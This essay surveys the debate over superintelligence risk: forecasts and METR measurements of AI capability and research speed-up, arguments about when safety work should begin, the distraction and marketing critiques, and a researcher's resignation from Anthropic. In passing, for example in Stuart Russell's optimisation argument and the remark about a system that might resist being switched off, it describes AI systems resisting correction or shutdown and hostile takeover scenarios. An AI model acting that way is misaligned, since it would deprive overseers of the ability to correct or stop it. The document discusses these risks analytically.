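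The theorem shows that Laplace's rule does no better than guessing when averaged over every possible sequence of heads and tails, because for every sequence that continues a pattern, another breaks it. But many patterns in the real world do continue, so the rule beats a program that always outputs 73%, and the rule is in turn beaten by a person, who will notice when heads and tails alternate. Some methods are therefore more general than others in any world that people care about, and the theorem gives no reason to think that human intelligence is the most general available.

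Yudkowsky answered the point about high IQs in a similar way, arguing that all human brains are roughly the same size and run at the same speed, so the differences between people are little guide to a machine that thinks a million times faster. Chimpanzees would have been wrong to infer from the limits of their cleverest member that no animal would ever reach the Moon. His favourite evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go in three days, without human examples, and surpassed all human knowledge of the game. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games against itself and always find out who won. Science mostly lacks these advantages. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between learning Go and learning to do research, but that is close to assuming what Chollet denied.

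Chollet's best argument is that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts soon hold it back. He pointed out that physics did not progress faster between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before, and he denied that human brains had ever been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed human bureaucracies. He argued that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had to use ordinary computers, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, which would still be a great deal. He also thought, correctly, that any graph of world GDP refuted the claim that self-improving systems grow linearly, though an economy that grows by a few per cent a year isn't growing explosively either.

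Researchers can now begin to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, examined this at Anthropic. Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), puts the possible speed-up at a factor of two. The evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

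Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, applied the result to the bottleneck question by splitting the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour must produce more research effort, and more effort must produce better AI. Chollet's bottleneck would appear at the second stage, where extra researchers are of little use without the computing power to run experiments. Davidson argued that a twofold speed-up without such a shortage rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, though the shortage may still come later. He concluded that full automation of AI research was much nearer than he had thought. He raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion afterwards only moderately, and called such an explosion "far from inevitable".

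Chollet may therefore still be right about the intelligence explosion. Superintelligence would still be possible, and he expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI over centuries. Scott Alexander noted on Slate Star Codex in 2015 that the two camps didn't differ much on dates either. The outgoing director of MIRI, like Bostrom, expected human-level AI later than the surveyed experts did. Alexander thought the camps disagreed about when to start preparing, and that this depended mostly on whether events might move too fast for anyone to prepare later.

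### What waiting costs

Starting safety work later raises the chance that it will be finished too late. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 9 years, and a 50% chance within 45. If the chance rises steadily between those dates, it grows by about 1.1 percentage points a year. If making such machines safe takes 15 years, researchers who start at once finish in year 15, with about a 17% chance that the machines have already arrived. Researchers who wait 20 years finish in year 35, when that chance is about 39%.

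This calculation treats a year of work in 2016 as equal to a year of work in 2036, an assumption Ng and LeCun would reject. If work in the first 20 years is only a fifth as useful as later work, those 20 years achieve as much as four later ones. That leaves 11 years of work, so the researchers finish in year 31. Even if they start at once, they have about a 34% chance of being late.

| Usefulness of work in the first 20 years | Work finished in year | Chance of being late |
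|---|---|---|
| As useful as later work | 15 | 17% |
| Half as useful | 25 | 28% |
| A fifth as useful | 31 | 34% |
| Useless (the same as waiting) | 35 | 39% |

In this example, starting early never increases the chance of being late. It lowers that chance by 22 percentage points if all the early work carries over, but if little does, it lowers the chance by less than five points and occupies researchers for two decades. Two people who accept the same forecast can therefore disagree about whether to start early because they disagree about how much of the work will carry over.

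Finishing late matters only if being unprepared is dangerous. Waiting 20 years adds about two percentage points to the total risk if an unprepared world has a one in ten chance of catastrophe, but almost nothing if that chance is one in a thousand. The example also depends on the forecast. In 2016, respondents who considered occupations instead of tasks put the 50% chance 121 years away. But the 2023 survey moved the 50% chance for tasks to 2047. Researchers who had waited 20 years from 2016 would finish in 2051, so they would more likely than not be late.

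Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, spent most of July 2017 asking researchers about the risk from superintelligence, including whether safety work should start now. In *Superintelligence Risk Project*, Kaufman (2017) wrote that early results give later researchers something to build on, but that the work gets easier as AI and hardware improve, and waiting lowers the risk of studying something that ends up not mattering. He leaned towards thinking the work "moderately more efficient to do later", which sounds closer to the second row of the table than to the third. Most of the value he saw in starting early came from building a field, with trained researchers and a tradition of doing such work well.

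Kaufman also found that researchers distinguished between kinds of safety work. They were mostly negative about MIRI's theoretical research on how an ideal agent should reason. Michael Littman told him that its deductions might be consistent with one another but that nobody was testing them against the world. Kaufman listed among the more promising projects a method by which a program learns its goal from people, so that programmers don't have to write it down. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT. The theoretical work has had no comparable use. Two cases are too few to show how often early safety work carries over to later systems, but they suggest that experiments on existing systems, which Scott Aaronson found missing when he kept his distance from alignment, carry over better than theory alone.

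Others would leave safety research until the last moment. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this view among the reasons people give against a slowdown. On this view, safety work goes best just before someone builds the dangerous system, so developers should get as close to that system as they can, stop, and do the work there. The plan requires them to recognise how close they are and then to stop.

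### Waiting for a signal

Most people who say it is too early to discuss superintelligence presumably expect to notice when the time comes. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that they won't, or at least won't agree that it has come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley filled a room with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. A student alone in the room responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

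Yudkowsky argues that people who see smoke coming under a door stay put more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than the smoke, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected the evidence that AGI is near to resemble the smoke, because people would always be able to argue about it.

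Yudkowsky also cited inventors who misjudged their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and oversaw the first one three years later. Russell likes to tell the story of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. These examples are selective, and a list of overdue inventions such as fusion power would suggest the opposite lesson. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people also said "fifty years" when the invention really was fifty years away, but he argued that not seeing how to build something feels the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

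Yudkowsky's most telling story is about a conference panel of famous AI researchers who agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and another named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs then scored 50% to 60%. A few months later, a breakthrough raised that to about 70%, so the prediction still held, but by a smaller margin than the panellist probably expected. If researchers hesitate to say what AI can't do within two years, they should be even less confident about predictions for the next fifty.

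### Forecasts and results

Since 2025, people have made enough precise forecasts about AI for others to score them. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models reached about an hour on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks in November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

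These numbers are less exact than they look, because METR sometimes has to estimate how long a person would take to complete a task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time is the more useful figure in a dispute about how soon superintelligence may arrive.

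Even forecasters who follow the field closely have struggled to predict this pace. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. By early March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is only a little above her prediction, although the two are hard to compare because METR changed to harder tasks.

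In October, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored a wider set of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress from the previous 18 months (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckoned that when company heads promised something within six months, a reader who expected it in six to 18 months would have done well. His own forecasts were also too slow. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

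Some predictions were too fast. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, superintelligence arrives during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, checked its measurable predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that actual progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Either pace would still bring superintelligence much sooner than Ng's hundreds of years. At 65%, the scenario's final climb to superintelligence would end by the middle of 2029, though they expected other factors to slow it further.

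The greatest surprise came in mathematics. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought that language models were not particularly good at producing insights near the frontiers of human knowledge. In August, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that this was "clearly no longer the case", now that they can solve important open problems in mathematics. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The 2017 argument that deep learning was stuck with narrow tasks such as image recognition no longer holds.

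Sceptics can argue that research judgement is harder to train than mathematics or code. Developers can train models on those subjects by rewarding correct answers, because a computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can't check whether a research question is promising. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the two researchers who describe AI as a normal technology, was not surprised. If this kind of judgement improves slowly, it could become the bottleneck that Chollet predicted, because machines that prove theorems would still need people to choose worthwhile problems.

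All these results concern ability. A model that finishes a 27-hour task may do exactly what its user wanted, and we couldn't learn from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis whether the system that wrote it would resist being switched off. Ng could be wrong about the date by centuries and still be right to see no path from his software to evil machines. The results weaken the claim that there is plenty of time, but they don't directly support the claim that superintelligence would be catastrophic.

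### Newport's missing innovations

Cal Newport, who called superintelligence a fairy tale, did not change his mind after the year's progress. He wrote in September 2026 that if superintelligent machines are possible at all, "we are many, many key technical innovations away from getting there". He added that making language models larger would not be nearly enough. He expected the near future to bring "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

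In an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport compared safety advocates to a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why anyone expects to clone a dinosaur. He complained that Yudkowsky goes straight to the consequences of superintelligence without ever explaining how people will get there. Newport also wrote that the best coding models struggled to consistently produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. METR's results have since made that remark outdated, but not his broader point that nobody can list the steps from here to superintelligence.

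A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the sceptics among them said it would take 15 years instead of five, the researcher argued, people should certainly be giving talks about fences. The researcher thought superintelligence might or might not arrive within 20 years, and noted that people plan that far ahead for pensions and infrastructure without proof of what will happen. Newport's count of missing innovations also can't be converted into years without knowing how fast innovations arrive, and that rate may be rising if AI is doubling the speed of research at Anthropic.

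Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait for superintelligence than many of his colleagues do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil estimated about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, with AI better than any human expert, before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. On that forecast, a 15-year safety programme that began today would finish about a year too late.

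## Does the discussion crowd out present harms and serve AI companies?

A person can expect superintelligence within ten years and still object to the way people talk about it. Some critics make the distraction argument, that the talk takes attention and money away from harms AI already causes. Others say it works as advertising for AI companies or helps them get the laws they want. Both charges became common in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Critics revived them in September 2026, when a young researcher's resignation from Anthropic led cable news to discuss human extinction.

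### The distraction argument

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The four researchers had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which they called "stochastic parrots". They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media was spreading, and power was concentrating in a few hands.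 They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them accountable for their products' outputs.

Gebru and colleagues also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people think of software as a being that acts by itself, and so shifts blame from the company to the machine. This would be a problem even if the public had time to consider every AI risk.

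The fullest statement of the distraction argument came out in the magazine Noema a few months later. Three of its four authors worked at Montreal universities and belonged to Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded, and the fourth was a vice president at Google. They were responding to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, took issue with the word "priority". Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. Attention is limited too, and people copy one another in deciding where to direct it. An asteroid strike is also a known existential risk, they pointed out, yet humanity spends little on preventing one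 because it is so unlikely. (Stuart Russell's asteroid, by contrast, was already on course.)

Some researchers expected certain rules meant to prevent extinction to interfere with other goals. Limits on the open release of models make sense if the fear is an autonomous system that nobody can control, but they also make AI less transparent and may protect monopolies. Filling out a questionnaire on how a research project might contribute to extinction could take time away from checking whether the results are reproducible or the model is biased.

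Richards and colleagues didn't want research on existential risk to stop, and they thought most of the people raising the alarm were sincere. They also acknowledged that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to safety. Their boldest claim was that prioritizing extinction risk may weaken work on known risks, whereas "the converse is not true". That follows only if work on present harms also protects people against a superintelligence. They believed it does, because a rogue AI would first need automated weapons or a fully automated economy, and people could intervene before either existed. A safety advocate who thinks alignment is a separate technical problem would say that money spent on fixing biased hiring software does nothing to solve it.

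Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (September 2026) that the net effect of a decade of doom talk has been to "make the Frontier AI companies wealthier and more powerful", because venture capitalists invest billions more after every warning. He also complained that safety groups have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars without producing a working solution to the core problem.

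Marcus also criticizes the companies. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause but not the statement on extinction, and he asked why people who believed in such a risk were working on the technology at all. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that Marcus expects AI to cause deaths and considers self-regulation insufficient.

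Journalists made similar complaints that month. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found it suspicious that the heads of AI companies were warning of extinction just as Americans across the political spectrum turned against data centres and schools began to ban AI from classrooms. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complained that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger of war between two nuclear powers.

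### What the argument has to show

For talk of extinction to crowd out present harms, three things have to be true:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. Extinction and present harms draw on the same supply, so that a story or a grant on one replaces a story or a grant on the other.
3. Extinction takes more from the supply than it brings in.

Hardly anyone denies the first claim. The other two are harder to establish, and critics often draw their conclusion from the first alone. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a year on AI, all about present harms. After an extinction scare it runs 150, with 40 about extinction and 110 about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen to 73%, but the number has risen by 10. A critic who looks at the share would conclude that the scare distracted from present harms, while a safety advocate who looks at the number would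 conclude the opposite.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) listed four effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction: it increases hype and investment, it lets executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether the effect took anything away from work on present harms.

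Marcus's charge about money is poorly supported. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and frightened other people at the same time. They also doubt that executives owe their influence to talk of extinction, since tobacco and energy executives were influential too and usually played the dangers down. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

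The veto is good evidence that catastrophic risk did not crowd out every other AI issue for one governor. But nobody knows what California would have passed if no one had been talking about extinction. The same uncertainty weakens the paper's point that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as extinction became a popular topic, since it might have grown faster otherwise. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper does acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data is urgent on one view of AI risk and may be useless on the other.

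### Experiments on readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. They preregistered the experiments, putting their hypotheses and planned analyses on record in advance.

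One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. This question seemed to mix up likelihood and significance, so in the second experiment the researchers replaced it with two questions, one about how likely each outcome was within ten years and one about how significant it would be. In the third experiment they asked all three questions.

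The table gives the main effects of the extinction headlines. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. These values include a correction for testing 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
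| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. Seven of the eight changes were increases, including five of the six that concern immediate harms, so alarm about extinction may even increase worry about AI in general. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

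The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. After reading about extinction, people thought that bias, misinformation and similar harms would matter less if they happened, as the distraction argument predicts. The result misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by only a thousandth, so a critic could fairly object to dismissing it on that ground. The larger third experiment gives a better reason for doubt. Calculations from its published figures suggest that the true effect there probably lies between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. The two experiments did differ, however, since half of the participants in the second were British and each person rated only one statement of each kind.

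A bigger problem is that ratings don't make people choose between risks. Someone who has just given extinction a 9 can also give deepfakes a 9, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose what goes on the front page. The ratings therefore test whether fear of extinction makes people less concerned about other things, which is only part of what Richards and colleagues claimed. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks, which does force a choice, but their main test relies on the ratings. They also measured opinions after five headlines rather than after years of news coverage.

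The experiments also did not involve anyone writing a law or awarding a grant. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that the discussion simply distracts individuals from present harms. But it likewise considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

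### Governments and research communities

The idea that AI could cause human extinction has certainly reached the people who set political agendas. In 2023, a Nature editorial told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, notes that the subject had come up in the White House, in 10 Downing Street and at the President's lectern in the European Parliament. This was before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It is much harder to find out whether present harms lost a place on those agendas, because there is no public record of what governments would otherwise have discussed.

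Extinction doesn't seem to have crowded out other concerns among people who study AI risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a University of Queensland Delphi study that asked each of its 272 experts to pick the three AI risks, out of 24, that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The loss of a shared reality and dangerous AI capabilities tied at 21.6%. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top choice got only about twice that. However, the question covered just five years, which favours present harms.

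If AI safety and AI ethics compete for researchers, the effect may be visible in who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select papers about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. By their keywords, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 mixed.

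They then drew a network linking people who had written a paper together. They included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, significantly more than in randomised versions of the network. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels.

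The divide is real, though some of the other numbers make it look deeper than it is. Roytburg and Miller stress that a tiny elite holds the communities together, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of that concentration would appear in any network where a few people write a great many papers. Their table also classifies 51% of the authors in the network as mixed. Because a single stray keyword can qualify an author, this doesn't show that half of them work in both fields, but it does show how much the measured divide depends on where the researchers draw the boundary.

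The study gives the distraction argument only weak support. Roytburg and Miller believe the argument contributes to the split between safety and ethics research, along with engineers' complaint that calls for "justice" are hard to turn into code. Co-authorship data can't confirm either explanation. If safety had drawn researchers away from ethics, one might expect far fewer ethics papers than safety papers, but the numbers are almost equal. However, two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, which raises the ethics count, and the study leaves out company reports, where a lot of safety work appears. Roytburg and Miller also argue that the split extends to policy. They say that major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics do not deal with catastrophic risk.

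### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a hard case for the claim that warnings are marketing. Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, announced it in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The first post had 169 million views within a week.

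Current employees backed Coxon in public, which was new. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected many of their posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave no probability of extinction but found the pace of development "frankly terrifying". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Five days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

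The most prominent rejection came from the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, who called the warning a "doom loop". He thought it expressed a fear of data centres and change, and that free markets and cooperation between industry and government could deal with the harms, as 杨 reports in *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类”*. Michael was not a neutral judge, since the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court and had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

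Other critics attacked Coxon's credentials. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job" (quoted in Osterhout, *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, 2026). Coxon had in fact been at Anthropic for four months, after more than two years at OpenAI. Marcus defended him and thought he was well placed to say what people inside the companies believed. But Marcus rejected the prediction itself, as Yann LeCun did the following month.

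### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that AI companies need investors and customers to believe their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that no technology sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. If AI can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." He considers the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", but he doesn't accuse anyone of lying and accepts that the risk may be real.

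Some of the facts fit. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and Serazio notes that both it and OpenAI were aiming for a trillion-dollar offering. The resignation was also at least partly planned. *I Agree With Jacob*, a programmer's blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. That suggests a press embargo, which many people use when they have a message to publicize.

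But Coxon's warnings are hard to explain as marketing. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. He did still own shares in OpenAI, which he accused of the same recklessness. He wrote that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, and such a ban would have hurt both companies. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety so far, but he worried about what competition would make it do later.

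Some companies have also behaved in ways that don't fit the theory that they spread fear to raise their value. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's staff agreements restricted employees from warning the authorities about safety risks. A company that wanted the publicity would have encouraged such warnings. And Lennard, who regards talk of extinction as convenient for the industry, mentions that AI stocks fell in the days after the September warnings.

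Serazio's version withstands these objections because it does not depend on anyone's intentions, but that also makes it hard to test. A test would have to compare investment after warnings with what it would have been without them, and neither he nor Marcus does this. Serazio does establish that a warning can have a commercial side effect, which a safety advocate can accept without withdrawing the warning.

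### The regulatory-capture charge

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules or regulators to serve its own interests. Critics who accuse AI companies of this say the companies talk about extinction to get rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million in revenue would have to close.

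Whether a rule motivated by fear of superintelligence serves big AI companies depends on its details. The pause letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the bill that Newsom vetoed was aimed at the largest models. Rules like these restrict the leading companies and leave startups alone. Newsom was concerned that the bill would burden California's AI companies. The limits on open release that worried Richards and colleagues, however, would remove free competitors to the models that big companies sell. An advocate can support either kind of rule out of fear of extinction, so anyone who suspects capture should look at whom a particular proposal would burden.

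The companies may also prefer to write the rules themselves. The day before Amodei agreed with Coxon on CNN, he published an essay on slowing down frontier AI. paddo compared the two men's proposals and found that they agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do. Coxon thought a private company should not make decisions this large, whereas Amodei's essay had Anthropic choose its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. Gebru and colleagues made a similar, serious criticism in 2023 when they demanded binding rules on disclosure. But this criticism is a reason to want stronger regulation, and someone who thought the danger was only a story that companies tell would conclude the opposite.

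### Motives and truth

Many people who warn of extinction have no AI company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, mainly so that he could criticise the industry freely. The day after Coxon resigned, he told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Many of the academics who signed the 2023 statement on extinction had no stake in the industry. They may have other motives, such as enjoying the role of prophet or receiving some of the billion dollars Marcus mentions.

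Some sceptics have financial interests too. A Google vice president co-wrote the Noema essay, and Nick Clegg was Meta's head of global affairs when he urged people to concentrate on AI's current problems. If a financial interest were enough to refute an argument, we would have to reject the sceptics' reassurances along with the warnings.

A financial motive can make a warning weaker evidence without making the danger less likely. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction, and then hears an executive warn about it. If the executive is 90% likely to give the warning whether or not the danger is real, because it helps sales, the listener has learned nothing and should stay at 5%. Now suppose the speaker has nothing to sell, and is 90% likely to give the warning if the danger is real but only 30% likely if it isn't. The listener should then raise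 the estimate to about 14%.

Coxon gave up his shares, which is good evidence that he believes what he says, but a sincere belief can still be mistaken. Colleagues who work in the same building and read the same arguments are not independent witnesses, so agreement among nine of them may be little stronger evidence than agreement between two.

Marcus separates these questions better than most critics. He accepts that people at the companies are sincerely afraid, and he presumes that machines will eventually become superintelligent. But he doubts that knowing how to train a model teaches anyone much about war or how the world works, and he asks how a hostile superintelligence would go from wanting people dead to killing everyone. The best attempt at an answer he has found is in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he considers that part of the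 book weak.

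## Why do some researchers feel their field is being mocked?

Some machine learning researchers feel that the superintelligence debate makes their field look ridiculous, and better forecasts would not change that. The public imagines them creating a monster, when most of them spend the day trying to make a program slightly more accurate. Journalists ask celebrities and philosophers questions they might have asked researchers. Critics accuse researchers of gambling with everyone's lives. Older researchers also remember that funding dried up after earlier periods of excitement about thinking machines.

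### Monsters and optimisation

Elon Musk made his remark about summoning a demon when AI mostly meant labelling photographs and ranking search results. A few months later, Popular Science joked about the image, assuring readers that researchers weren't installing "firewalled summoning chambers", in a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes.

Careful safety advocates also reject the idea of AI as a monster. In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts showed respondents a version of Stuart Russell's argument about AI risk. Russell first dismisses "spooky emergent consciousness" and then describes a problem in optimisation. When a program adjusts n variables to get the best score, but the score depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values because the score doesn't penalise this.

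Suppose a scheduling program divides a lorry driver's ten-hour shift between driving and rest, and its score counts only deliveries. The program controls two variables (n = 2) but its score depends on only one (k = 1), so it sets rest to zero. An engineer who notices this can add rest to the score. Russell worries about a system that acts on so much of the world that nobody can list everything people care about, and that has a reason to resist correction. A researcher can doubt that anyone will build such a system, but the argument treats the field's work as engineering.

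### What researchers think the public gets wrong

In the same survey, AI Impacts asked how much of people's concern about future risks from AI comes from misunderstandings of AI research. The 118 researchers who answered chose from a five-point scale from "hardly at all" to "almost entirely". Katja Grace, who helped run the survey, wrote in a blog post that most of them thought the concern was largely due to misunderstandings (Grace, 2017). She added that this did not mean the respondents themselves were unconcerned.

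Seventy-four of them also described the most important misunderstandings in their own words. One person sorted the replies into groups and another checked the sorting. These are the largest groups in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016):

| What people get wrong | Respondents | Share of the 74 |
|---|---|---|
| They underestimate how far off AGI is at the current rate of progress | 13 | 18% |
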